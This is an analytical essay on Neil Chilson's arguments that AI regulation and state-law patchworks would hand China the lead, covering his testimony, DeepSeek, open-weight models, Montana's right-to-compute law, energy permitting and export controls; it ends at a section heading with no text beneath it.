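# Neil Chilson on AI Regulation and Competition with China

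## Who Neil Chilson is and why he says regulation would help China

Neil Chilson is an American lawyer and computer scientist who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes laws and a culture friendly to emerging technology. He argues that heavy regulation would cause the United States to lose its lead in AI to China. According to ICLE's *Neil Chilson*, a profile from the International Center for Law & Economics, he began as a software developer, practiced telecommunications law, and then joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and antitrust. There he advised Acting Chairman Maureen Ohlhausen and served as acting chief technologist. He later worked on technology policy at Stand Together and the Charles Koch Institute, both part of businessman Charles Koch's philanthropic network, and at Utah State University's Center for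 Growth and Opportunity. He moved from that center to the Abundance Institute, according to ITIF's *Neil Chilson*, a profile from a Washington think tank.

A few terms recur in Chilson's work. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models with large amounts of compute, meaning chips, data centers and electricity. Lawmakers can regulate how developers build models, or they can regulate what people do with them, as the US already does with the software inside medical devices and cars. Chilson favors regulating uses, an approach known as use-based regulation. Preemption is a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject. Whether Congress should preempt state AI laws was still in dispute in December 2026, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

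### The argument, step by step

Chilson's fullest statement dates from March 2025, when the White House asked the public what its planned AI Action Plan should contain. He and Josh Smith, the Abundance Institute's energy policy lead, replied with *Comment on Request for Information* (2025). Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The United States leads in AI, and the lead matters for prosperity and security.
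2. Differing state rules, rules on models instead of uses, and slow energy permits hold American developers back.
3. China is close enough to take the lead if they slow down.
4. Washington should therefore override restrictive state laws and clear the other barriers.

Few people in the debate dispute that the US leads. Chilson's argument for why the lead matters is mostly economic. In his oral statement to a House subcommittee on April 1, 2025, published in *America's AI Moonshot* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2025), he cited a forecast that AI would have a $19.9 trillion global economic impact through 2030. He also cited research in which AI raised workers' productivity by up to 43 percent on certain tasks, and described a future in which traffic accidents fall by as much as 90 percent. He says much less about security. The March comment lists it among the benefits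 of AI, but Chilson and Smith never explain what a rival country could do with the lead.

He is more specific about the barriers. Chilson and Smith counted more than 700 AI bills before state legislatures at the end of February 2025 and complained that Colorado had already passed a broad AI law that nobody knew how to implement. Their objection to rules on models rests on one claim, that general-purpose models "pose no inherent consumer risks until applied to specific purposes." If that is right, a rule on the model burdens every harmless use to reach a few harmful ones. Chilson told the subcommittee that a regulator who looks at uses is closer to the harm. Anyone who thinks a sufficiently capable model is dangerous in itself will reject the claim about inherent risk, and most of the case for use-based rules depends on that claim.

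The day after that hearing, Chilson argued in written testimony to a House antitrust subcommittee, *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (2025), that regulation would slow the whole field by reducing competition. Compliance takes lawyers, staff and software, an expense that a large company can absorb but a startup often can't. That leaves fewer newcomers to challenge the incumbents and force everyone to improve. He drew on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms often shape regulation to keep rivals out.

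Energy is the remaining barrier, and it takes up nearly half of the March comment. Data centers need power, and Chilson and Smith reported that two out of three federal environmental reviews take longer than the two-year statutory limit. Among reviews completed in 2024, the median length was 2.2 years and the mean was 3.8. Chilson and Smith also compared the Connecticut Yankee nuclear plant, which took five years to build and cost about $1 billion in today's money, with the Vogtle reactor in Georgia, which took 14 years and cost more than $30 billion.

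In the comment, the two men asked the president to declare a single, light-touch national regime and to have agencies spell out when a state would lose federal funds because of its AI laws. They also wanted agencies to speed up permits in friendly states, and the attorney general to prepare to back a lawsuit under the dormant commerce clause, the constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade. In the April 2 testimony, Chilson made six requests of Congress, starting with preemption. The others included limits on developers' liability for what third parties do with their models, and a legal right to compute.

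### How much of the argument is about China

The March comment says surprisingly little about China. It runs to about fourteen pages of argument, with four recommendations on AI policy and four on energy, and names China once: "If we stumble or slow, China is poised to take the lead." That sentence is the entire third step of the argument, and it has no footnote, although the document has 22. The closest thing to a second mention is a test that Chilson and Smith propose for new federal rules. Officials would ask whether a regulation makes the US a leader or a laggard.

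Chilson never said "China" at the April 1 hearing. He told the subcommittee that a "race for AI dominance" was underway. Later, when asked why Microsoft wanted power from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he said that companies were racing each other and that the race was also international. Representative Gary Palmer spoke of an arms race with China, and Representative Scott Perry picked up Chilson's word "race" and added that the opponent was often China. The ranking Democrat, Maxwell Frost, agreed that the US needed to keep its edge but warned against letting fear of foreign adversaries produce a "scorched earth AI policy." The arms-race language at the hearing was therefore not Chilson's, though he did not object to it.

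In his April 2 testimony, Chilson mentions China and Chinese companies half a dozen times, nearly always as evidence that competition in AI is healthy. He says Chinese chipmakers compete with Nvidia, Chinese cloud providers push down prices, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has disrupted the whole industry. He accuses the European Union, not China, of harming American AI, and calls its laws protectionist. He also sees "no signs of winner-take-all dynamics" in the industry. He was talking about companies, and countries may differ, but the remark is hard to square with the idea that America's economic future depends on winning a race. Losing the lead is less alarming if it changes hands from year to year.

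There is little on record from Chilson for the second half of 2025. He discussed the finished AI Action Plan on a podcast with Newt Gingrich, the former House speaker. According to Gingrich 360's summary, Chilson stressed AI's importance for US global dominance, and the two discussed European regulation and Taiwan's role in chip production. Chilson also spoke to Reason, a libertarian magazine, and compared state laws to laboratory experiments: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." His example was a California privacy agency whose rules on automated decisions force companies to re-engineer products they sell nationwide.

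He developed the thought in an April 2026 essay, *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, which defends the White House's short framework for a federal AI law. He wrote that developers train a model in one state and deploy it in all of them, so if several states impose different duties on frontier developers, the strictest state ends up governing people who never voted for its legislators. The essay mentions China only in a sentence fragment near the end, where it lists "More advantage handed to China" among the consequences if the effort failed. He also cited a letter in which more than thirty organizations warned about ceding AI leadership to global competitors.

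Chilson's domestic argument changed between spring 2025 and spring 2026. In 2025 he emphasized the number of bills and the cost of complying with them. By 2026 he was emphasizing consistency and democratic legitimacy, and took care to show that the framework left states real powers, including zoning and the enforcement of general laws. In both years he mentioned China in only a line or so, to raise the stakes. Most of his case for preemption would stand without those references, though it would lose more of its urgency.

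### Do state rules hold developers back?

The bill counts are the most quoted part of the case. Chilson and Smith cited more than 700 state AI bills in late February 2025, and Chilson told both House subcommittees in early April that the figure had passed 900. Both figures come from MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents the legislatures, counted only about 550 bills in at least 45 states that May, in a press release opposing a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation (NCSL, 2025). The two organizations must define an AI bill differently.

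Most state AI bills don't pass. By July 2025, 38 states had passed about 100 AI measures, according to the NCSL figures in Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), an article that takes Chilson's side on preemption. That is between one in ten and one in five of the bills introduced, depending on whose total one uses. A hundred measures in one year is a lot, but it is far fewer than 900, and the count doesn't reflect how much each measure requires.

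Chilson's later writing offers a decent reply to this. If the strictest state sets the standard for everyone, the number of laws hardly matters, since one demanding law in California is enough. States were also regulating AI more and more six months after President Trump warned them not to, as ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

That reply contradicts Chilson's claim in the same essay that differing state laws would make it impossible for any company to comply with fifty regimes at once. If a company can satisfy every state by following the strictest one, compliance is possible, and its cost is the cost of that one set of rules. Compliance would be impossible only if obeying one state's law meant breaking another's, and Chilson names no such pair of laws in the comment, the April 2 testimony or the essay.

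The American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility used software to compare the text of 1,804 state and federal bills, and they report that legislators often borrow and refine each other's language (ACLU and CNTR, 2026). Fifty wholly unrelated regimes are therefore unlikely, but similar laws can still make developers duplicate work. An article in the legal publication Lawfare illustrates this with New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of frontier models. If a handful of states passed their own equivalents, developers would soon be hiring different auditors in different states to measure different things. This is the best version of the patchwork argument; it comes from Chilson's allies and applies even when the laws are nearly identical.

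Nobody in this exchange measures the cost of complying with state AI laws. Chilson's three texts rely on Stigler's theory and give no estimate for any state law. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asserts, also without an estimate, that conflicting laws fall hardest on small businesses. Kak and Myers-West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, say that the complaint about burdensome state laws has no basis in fact and that the laws are targeted and easy to administer. *Schneier on Security's Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* treats the patchwork-and-China argument as convenient for companies that also want bailouts and energy subsidies, which may be true but doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

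The startup argument is strongest against a statute like Colorado's, which reaches ordinary businesses that use AI in decisions about people. It is weaker against California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the two AI safety bills that drew the most attention, because both aim at frontier developers, who are few and rich. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues more broadly that the safety rules legislators have proposed are too modest to decide the race.

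In his 2026 essay, Chilson credits the Trump administration with nearly $3 trillion of investment in AI and related technology and with continued American dominance in model development. All this came during and after the year in which states passed those hundred or so measures. By his own account, then, state regulation had not ended the US lead by the spring of 2026. He could plausibly answer that the damage is still to come, or that investment would have been even higher without the state laws.

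The energy claim has better support. At the April 2025 hearing, Josh Levi, who represents data center owners, testified that a data center takes 18 months to two years to build, while energy projects spend an average of five years on permits alone. Levi's members have an obvious interest, but the gap is wide. Chilson slightly overstated his own comparison when he told the subcommittee that Texas added almost double the generating capacity of other US grids between 2021 and 2023. The figures in his comment are 25 gigawatts for Texas and 15 for the next-highest grid, which is about two-thirds more. The consumer advocate Tyson Slocum objected at the same hearing that forecasters routinely overestimate electricity demand and that ratepayers could end up paying for plants nobody needs. Permitting is also separate from AI law. Congress could approve power lines faster and leave every state AI statute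 in place, so evidence of slow permits doesn't support preemption.

Readers who accept that differing state rules are costly may still disagree about the remedy. *Heritage Foundation's You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, from a conservative think tank that one might expect to side with Chilson, calls for federal standards before preemption, arguing that Americans won't adopt AI they don't trust. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed preempting state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Chilson asks Congress to override only "restrictive" laws, and in 2025 he held up Utah's AI act, which includes a program for supervised experiments, as a model. Under his approach, someone would have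 to decide which state laws resemble Utah's and which resemble Colorado's.

### China regulates its developers too

If regulation makes a country fall behind in AI, it should hold China back too. China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Companies that offer chatbots or image generators to the Chinese public must keep the output within the state's content rules, and those whose services can sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Officials show no sign of relaxing these rules. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a "comprehensive security barrier" for AI. Hengesbaugh discusses this appeal in *Thought for the week* as part of an argument that runaway development does not serve China's interests.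 Chinese models have still gained on American ones. In *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, Kynge (2026) describes a government that wants to write the world's rules for AI while its companies catch up.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that oversight by itself makes a country lose a race. The Heritage piece says, "China isn't going to beat us because they have less AI oversight."

Chilson does not discuss China's rules in his comment, testimony or essay, but he could give a good reply. Yu (2026) notes in *China's Approach to AI* that many observers describe Chinese regulation as "vertical", meaning that the state writes separate rules for particular technologies and services, whereas the European Union has one "horizontal" law for all AI. The Interim Measures exempt research, as well as services that a company does not offer to the public in China. A Chinese lab can therefore train a frontier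 model under fairly light rules and face the heavy ones when it launches a product in China. Apart from the censorship, this is close to the use-based regulation Chilson wants. The measures are also national, so developers do not have to reconcile different rules from provinces such as Guangdong and Zhejiang.

The reply is fair, and it narrows his claim. It suggests that a country can regulate AI a good deal and stay competitive if the rules are uniform and fall mainly on products. A single federal law with real duties for developers might meet those conditions, although Chilson asks for something much lighter. The comparison can't show how much Chinese companies have lost to their own government's rules, because they also have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, and nobody can observe how they would have done with less regulation.

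Whether regulation would help China overtake the US also depends on what they are competing in. Chilson and Smith want to keep the American lead in both "development and deployment." Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that shortages at home and Beijing's priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete in areas other than frontier models. A country could have the best models and still fall behind in using AI. State laws that slow the training of frontier models would contribute little to that, but laws that make hospitals or small manufacturers wary of using AI might contribute a good deal. Those laws regulate uses of AI, which is the kind of regulation Chilson prefers.

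## What Chilson said DeepSeek showed

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that reasons through a problem in steps before it answers. Adam Thierer (2025), a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that R1 competed well with the leading American models at a lower cost. People still argue about how much lower. A week after the launch, American stocks lost about $1 trillion, including $589 billion for the chipmaker Nvidia, and some market watchers blamed R1. DeepSeek's chatbot also overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's store.

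Officials in Washington had not been paying attention to DeepSeek. The newsletter *From the New World* reported that its writer never heard anyone there mention the company in 2024, and attributed this to a lag of about two years between what engineers know and what officials know. Thierer had told Congress in June 2024 that American developers were firmly in the lead. Yet DeepSeek was hardly a secret. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had been buying Nvidia chips by the thousand since 2021 and explained his strategy at length to a Chinese publication in July 2024.

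DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds. A model is called open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its weights. Ben Brooks, a fellow quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), pointed out that people could run R1 independently of DeepSeek, test it for bad behavior and undo its censorship. A government that bans the app still can't recall weights that people have already copied.

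### Chilson's reading

Nearly all of Chilson's documented remarks on DeepSeek in 2025 date from April 2, when he testified to the House antitrust subcommittee. In February he joined a Federalist Society panel on DeepSeek and Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build up American AI, but the society's listing has no transcript. When he talked about China on the Federalist Radio Hour late in the year, he was discussing state laws and data centers.

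The April hearing was about whether a few big companies control AI, and Chilson used DeepSeek as evidence that they don't. In his written testimony, he said DeepSeek had "rocked the ecosystem" with powerful frontier models built on "uniquely efficient algorithms." He cited it, along with ChatGPT, as a newcomer that had forced established companies to adapt. If a little-known company can do that, they can't relax, and antitrust officials have little to fix. He concluded that the biggest threat to competition in AI was overregulation.

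DeepSeek supports only the first half of that argument. For the second half, Chilson relied on Stigler's theory and the cost of compliance, and he never claimed that American rules had helped DeepSeek catch up. He even used the phrase "arms race" approvingly in this testimony, to describe companies that must keep spending to stay competitive, which gives consumers better translation and safer self-driving cars.

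Chilson wrote that eleven developers around the world had achieved "GPT-4-level" models in 2024, referring to OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That figure is weaker support than it looks, because the Epoch AI list he cited counts models trained with about as much computation as GPT-4, whether or not they perform as well. By Chilson's own account, DeepSeek had just shown that a company could do a lot with less computation. His general point still holds, since DeepSeek's success means there were serious competitors beyond those with the biggest training runs.

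Chilson supported open-weight models before R1 was released. He and a colleague, Logan Whitehair, made the case for them to a Commerce Department agency in March 2024, and he repeated it in the April testimony. Small companies can build on an open-weight model without paying to train their own, then compete on how well they adapt it to a particular job. In the long run, the underlying models may become a commodity, and profits may move to compute, private data and applications. Chilson asked Congress to support open models and warned that limits on developing or distributing them would harm competition. He could cite Lina Khan, the Biden administration's FTC chair, and Vice President JD Vance as sympathizers.

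At the time there were few federal limits to remove. According to the Atlantic Council, the Biden administration's final AI framework restricted the most advanced closed models but not open-weight ones. President Trump had not yet issued any guidance on open models. Chilson was mostly trying to prevent future rules.

The commodity argument complicates the rest of his case, though. Chilson wrote that if everyone has good open models, the models "may not be a sustainable competitive advantage." If the same holds for countries, a lead in compute or AI adoption would matter more than having the best model.

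### What he told the subcommittee about China

Representative Harriet Hageman asked Chilson how Chinese subsidies might affect global competition, according to the published record of the hearing, the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He replied that China's system is largely state-sponsored and designed from the top, with the Communist Party involved in everything. He said it produces "surprises occasionally," such as DeepSeek, because it has money and talented people. He said the American system would still win "if we don't tie one or both hands behind our back," because it has the talent and the investment and rewards people for trying things.

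Chilson's answer to Hageman, where he treats DeepSeek as the odd success of a system that ought to lose, doesn't fit well with his written testimony, where he describes it as an inventive newcomer in a healthy global market. The Stanford account is closer to the testimony. Liang thought Chinese companies had enough capital but lacked confidence and the ability to organize talented people. While most of his Chinese competitors built applications on models such as Meta's Llama, he wanted to do original research. He bought his own chips and bet on an unfashionable idea, which is just what Chilson admires about American founders, so DeepSeek is weak evidence that the Chinese system can't produce such people.

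Hageman then asked what would happen if China became dominant in AI. Chilson mentioned cultural and national security consequences and, when she pressed him for examples, chose cybersecurity. He said that AI helps both attackers and defenders, that American infrastructure needs protection, and that "being ahead in that race matters a lot." His short answer gave a concrete account of what a rival could do with the lead, which the comment he and Smith had filed in March did not.

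Representative Lou Correa, a Democrat, agreed that overregulation could hurt American companies, but he argued that cuts to university research, hostility to immigrants and unpredictable tariffs would do long-term damage to the country's position. Chilson agreed that universities and immigrants had both played an enormous role in developing AI. Asked whether cutting research funding would hurt the supply of future leaders in AI, he said, "I'm honestly not sure." He later told Hageman that he did not want the US to copy China's top-down investment. Correa also sent the witnesses written questions. The published record lists Chilson's reply but does not include its text.

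### Thierer's more alarmed reading

Six days later, at a House science subcommittee hearing on DeepSeek, Thierer drew a much darker lesson. He headed the first part of his statement "China Has Caught Up" and said that his worst fears had come true. He was as troubled by how quickly other releases followed R1 as by R1 itself. Within two months, Alibaba and Tencent had released strong models, and a startup called Manus had launched an AI agent. Thierer overstated Alibaba's achievement when he said that its model outperformed R1. The Reuters article he cited was about Alibaba's claim to have beaten V3, an earlier DeepSeek model.

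Thierer thinks Chinese leaders understand that AI is central to economic and military strength, that it carries cultural values and speech rules abroad, and that its influence depends on how widely people use it. He accused China of flooding the market with cheap, capable systems, as it had in other industries. He also worried that R1's built-in censorship would spread Chinese speech rules abroad. Brooks's point about open weights is a partial answer, because a developer who downloads R1 can remove the censorship, though most people who use the app presumably never will.

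Chilson's written testimony contains none of this alarm, but his recommendations overlap heavily with Thierer's. Both men wanted to encourage open models, expand energy supply and override state AI laws, and Thierer cited Chilson's April 1 testimony on energy. Thierer also proposed a campaign to attract foreign scientists and engineers, which is not among Chilson's six requests to Congress. In the R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China’s DeepSeek Moment, Part 3*, he told the left to give up "fear-based rhetoric" about AI and the right to stop bashing Big Tech.

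One analyst sees healthy competition and another sees a Sputnik moment, yet both recommend much the same policies, so DeepSeek probably didn't persuade them. Each held these views before R1 came out. Tom Wheeler (2025), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, predicted on January 31 that some people would seize on DeepSeek as a reason to eliminate domestic oversight and let Big Tech become more powerful. The part about oversight describes Chilson's use of DeepSeek fairly well, but the part about Big Tech is less fair to him, since he opposes regulation partly because he thinks it protects the biggest companies.

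### Does DeepSeek show that regulation loses leads?

Unlike Chilson, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, linked R1 to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. He said R1 vindicated Trump's decision to repeal the order, which he believed had "hamstrung" American companies. Trump revoked it on January 20, the day DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek did narrow the gap while the order was in force.

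But the order had imposed little on developers by then. At the hearing, Chilson described it as a call for agencies across the government "to figure out how to regulate AI." Wu (2025) writes in *Techno-Federalism*, a law review article on the US-China AI race, that the federal government has taken a limited role in regulating AI while the states lead. The broadest state law, Colorado's, had not taken effect. To whatever extent DeepSeek caught up, it did so with competitors that worked under few binding AI rules. Its success therefore can't show that regulation causes the loss of a lead, though it does show that light regulation doesn't guarantee a long one.

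Representative Jerrold Nadler, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pushed the point further by putting two articles into the record. One was about how many more AI regulations China has than the US, and he said the other showed Chinese AI growing rapidly despite stronger antitrust enforcement. Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, who shares Chilson's views on preemption, had told the subcommittee that Chinese developers certainly don't face the hurdle of a patchwork of rules. She is mostly right about national law, but Wu finds that local governments in China play a pivotal part in implementing and experimenting with AI policy, and sees both countries drifting toward a more fragmented approach.

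Chilson's side can reasonably reply that DeepSeek shows how little room the US has for new regulatory burdens, even if it doesn't show that regulation caused the gap to shrink. With such a small lead, even a short delay could let China catch up.

The strength of this reply depends on the size of the American lead, and Congress heard three different estimates of it within one week in April 2025. Correa thought the lead had fallen from a couple of years to perhaps two months, or even a couple of weeks. Thierer said China had caught up. Tim Fist (2025), of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, put DeepSeek about eight months behind the American frontier and stressed that it relied on American technology. A rule that delays each new model by two weeks would be a nuisance if the lead were eight months, but would eliminate a lead of two weeks.

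The reply also depends on the rules in question delaying frontier models. A duty to publish a safety plan or to tell customers that they are talking to a machine doesn't necessarily delay a training run. And if there is so little room for delay, anything else that slows American developers is just as urgent, including the research cuts, lost immigrants and tariffs that Correa listed. To justify calling overregulation the biggest threat, Chilson would have to show that it does more harm than those do, and he didn't try. He was, however, talking about threats to competition within the industry, where that is a little easier to show.

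### The gap in late 2026

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, recalculated the gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). He used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs standard tests on models. On December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

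Comparing open and closed models is a rough way to compare China and the US, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But it leaves out closed Chinese models and anything American developers have built but not released. Raschka and Fist also measured different things, so Raschka's three months and Fist's eight don't show that the gap has more than halved.

Three months is still short, which supports the argument about room. It also suggests that Chilson was right to treat Chinese developers as permanent competitors rather than the source of a single surprise. Ergo's position is harder for him to use. American companies are ahead with closed models and behind with open ones, and Raschka's figures don't link this to regulation. A company may keep its best weights private because it makes more money that way, and preempting state laws wouldn't change that.

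In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a gap in cybersecurity about twice as long as the one Raschka found for general performance. Chilson chose cybersecurity as his example when Hageman asked why the lead matters, and there the US had a longer lead than the general scores imply. But the finding also raises a problem for his support of open weights. If open models stay that far behind, anyone with enough hardware will be able to run a model that can do to a power company's network what the best closed models could do about half a year earlier, and the developer will have no way to withdraw it. Chilson could answer that defenders get the same tools, and that the leading American developers give them a head start. Whether half a year is enough depends on how fast hospitals and utilities fix their systems.

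The third piece of evidence is American companies' adoption of Chinese open-weight models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that both startups and large companies were using them, as The Record described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These companies chose the models because they work well and are cheap and easy to customize. The examples show that well-known companies use the models, but not what share of American AI runs on them.

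Chilson predicted much of this in 2025. He said that open models would let companies skip the cost of training and compete on applications, and Cursor's maker is doing roughly that. An American business that builds a better product on a free Chinese model is better off, and it is hard to call that losing a race. The chairs see a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. Their concern is close to Thierer's third lesson, about influence through wide use, and to Melugin's question to the antitrust subcommittee about whether the US wants the world to build on American or Chinese products. The companies' reasons also give little support to the claim that overregulation is the main threat, since price and ease of customization are matters of business strategy at least as much as of law.

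The chairs want to build up American open models, which Chilson would presumably welcome. They also want to bar Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. In his April testimony, Chilson warned against restricting open models and did not distinguish between American and Chinese weights. When Hageman asked how Congress might protect American AI companies, he answered, "I don't know that they need protection from Congress."

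## Export controls and computing power

In the same answer to Hageman, according to the House Judiciary Committee record, Chilson said that American AI companies need to be able to build and to "get the supplies and the data that they need." A frontier developer's main supplies are chips and electricity. In Washington, "compute policy" can mean denying chips to a rival country, restricting what people in the United States do with their computers, or helping companies build more data centers and power plants. Chilson has detailed positions on the last two but has said much less about denying chips to China.

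### The right to compute

In March 2025, Chilson and Smith proposed a law that would let government restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where doing so is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." American courts apply much the same test, known as strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and many laws fail it.

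The wording matches a Montana bill that Chilson and Smith cited and that became law the following month. The *Right to Compute Act* (2025) made Montana the first jurisdiction in the world with such a law, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that supports the idea. Pluribus News traced the bill to the Frontier Institute, a free-market group in Montana, and reported that a New Hampshire lawmaker had drafted a similar measure largely in response to President Biden's executive order on AI, which the lawmaker thought might favor big companies over startups.

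To see how the test works, suppose Montana required a license to train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. This cutoff is a compute threshold. Biden's order introduced the first one, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts. The EU's AI Act has one too, and California's SB 1047 would have added another if the governor hadn't vetoed it. The Montana rule would be stricter than all three, since none of them required a license.

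The license would count as a government action under Montana's definition, which covers any law, rule, condition, test or permit by which a state or local body restricts the common or intended use of computing resources. A federal license would not count, because the act applies only to state and local government and disclaims any effect on federal law.

Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and nearly any other tool, digital or analog, that helps someone process information. A building full of Nvidia chips clearly qualifies. The act protects these resources only when their owner uses them for lawful purposes. The state might argue that unlicensed training is unlawful and therefore unprotected, but that argument would let legislators avoid the act by banning any use they liked.

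Montana's sentence also describes the restrictions as infringing "citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression," a clause that Chilson and Smith's version lacks. A developer might have to prove such an infringement before the test applies, or the legislature may have declared that every restriction on computing is one. The act's findings state the rule without the clause, which favors the second reading.

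The state would then need a compelling interest, which the act defines as one "of the highest order in protecting the public." Its examples include stopping fraud, protecting minors from deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centers. Catastrophic misuse of AI isn't among them, but the list is open-ended. A court would surely accept that keeping people from making biological weapons is important enough.

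The "demonstrably necessary" requirement is harder to satisfy. A license applies before training, when there is no model to test, so the state would have to rely on tests of earlier models and on experts who disagree. If the court shared Chilson's view that general-purpose models pose no inherent risk to consumers, the state would probably lose on this requirement.

The remaining requirement is narrow tailoring, and the act also requires that no less restrictive means would suffice. A high threshold has the advantage of reaching only a few rich companies. But *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which supports thresholds, calls training compute an imperfect proxy for risk. It recommends using thresholds to trigger notification and further scrutiny, and warns against using them alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. A challenger would cite that recommendation, since a duty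 to notify is less restrictive than a license. The state could cite Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which argues that many alternative measures become available only after a company has released its model, when it may be too late.

The license would probably fail. A duty to notify the state and test the model would have a better chance, but the state would have to justify that too, because Montana's definition of a government action includes a "test" and a "condition." One legislature generally can't bind the next, so Montana could pass a licensing law next year and exempt it from the act. Agencies, counties and cities can't do that, so the right constrains them most.

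Gizmodo reports that critics say these laws mainly benefit large corporations by limiting what states and localities can do about AI projects. The critics are right about who benefits in the licensing example, since only large corporations train models that big. The State Policy Network, which supports the laws, has a better example in Colorado, where it says a right to compute would give small businesses a defense against extra requirements that apply only because they use software.

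Montana's legislators weakened one safety provision before passage. The title of the bill that Chilson and Smith cited called for shutdowns of AI-controlled critical infrastructure. The enacted law instead requires whoever runs such a system to write a risk management policy, and only after deploying the system.

### Power plants and permits

Chilson and Smith's energy proposals would increase the supply of compute. Their model is Texas, which added 25 gigawatts of capacity from 2021 to 2023. The next-highest grid, PJM in the eastern US, added 15. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

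Chilson and Smith credit Texas's "connect and manage" approach to new power plants. Texas pays plants only for energy and connects them quickly, on the understanding that the grid operator may order them to cut their output when the grid is under strain. PJM has a capacity market, which pays plants to be available when the grid needs them. Before a new plant can join, engineers must study whether the grid can handle it, and expensive upgrades often follow. PJM also offers an energy-only connection, but it takes just as long as the full one, so developers largely ignore it.

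The two men want the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the major grids outside Texas, to aim to connect new power plants and new large users within a year. They also want it to take account of data centers that bring their own power or can move their work elsewhere when the local grid is stressed.

The Texas figures suggest that connection rules matter, especially since PJM is the larger grid. But they don't show how much of the difference comes from those rules, because Texas also has plenty of sun, wind and open land. The comment doesn't discuss what a grid gives up without a capacity market, which is meant to ensure that enough plants are available in an emergency.

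Chilson and Smith propose that federal agencies reviewing permits ignore speculative and cumulative environmental effects, run their reviews at the same time, and exempt whole classes of projects. The exemptions would cover grid expansion, upgrades to nuclear plants and new reactors on approved sites. Fist described narrower exemptions in a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode (Frazier, Egan and colleagues, 2025) recorded hours after the White House released its AI Action Plan. He said an agency can't exempt a whole large reactor but can exempt soil sampling or the installation of transformers, which add months to a project. He expected executive action to have a moderate effect and thought Congress would have to do the rest.

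Chilson and Smith also want to change nuclear safety rules. Regulators assume that any dose of radiation adds to the risk, and they tell plants to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable." Chilson and Smith object that this standard has no clear stopping point, so a company that finds a cheaper way to build may have to spend the savings on reducing radiation further. They want standards that consider the size and timing of a dose. They also urge the administration to settle a lawsuit by Texas, Utah and a nuclear startup in the plaintiffs' favor, which would let states license small reactors.

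The comparison with China helps Chilson most on energy. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security said on the podcast that China had brought 400 gigawatts online in the previous year, sixteen times what Texas added in three years. Fist cited an Anthropic estimate that training one of its most advanced models would take five gigawatts by about 2028. If those figures are roughly right, slow construction is a serious handicap for the US, whatever states do about AI.

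### What Chilson has said about export controls

Chilson's clearest known remarks on export controls come from the same podcast, where he discussed the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration later dropped it. The rule put countries into three tiers and, according to ITIF (2025), capped the number of advanced chips that 120 countries could receive, including Israel, India and Singapore.

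Chilson called the AI diffusion rule "kind of an anti-diffusion rule." He objected that it covered friends and allies, who would have to "beg for chips from America." He preferred the new plan to sell those countries the full range of American AI, from chips to applications. He said that if the US didn't supply them, China would, though he was at least partly describing the Trump administration's view.

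Egan replied that the US should still be very careful about chips, which she considers its most defensible advantage. Chilson didn't dispute this. He said the administration's plan already looked like "pretty managed trade," with a lot of potential for micromanagement, and that it might achieve some of her goals. Given his views on government planning, this sounds like mild criticism, but he didn't say what he would do instead.

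None of this shows whether Chilson would allow sales of advanced chips to China. Objecting to rationing India's chips is compatible with wanting a complete ban on sales to China. The March comment makes no recommendations about chip exports. Chilson's record on the later disputes over Nvidia's sales to China is too limited to place him on either side, and his allies' opinions can't be assumed to be his.

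Chilson told Frazier and colleagues that the rivalry with China would help keep Washington committed to AI dominance. He thought the idea that the US could simply be careful on its own side now had "less narrative juice."

### Do chip controls protect the American lead?

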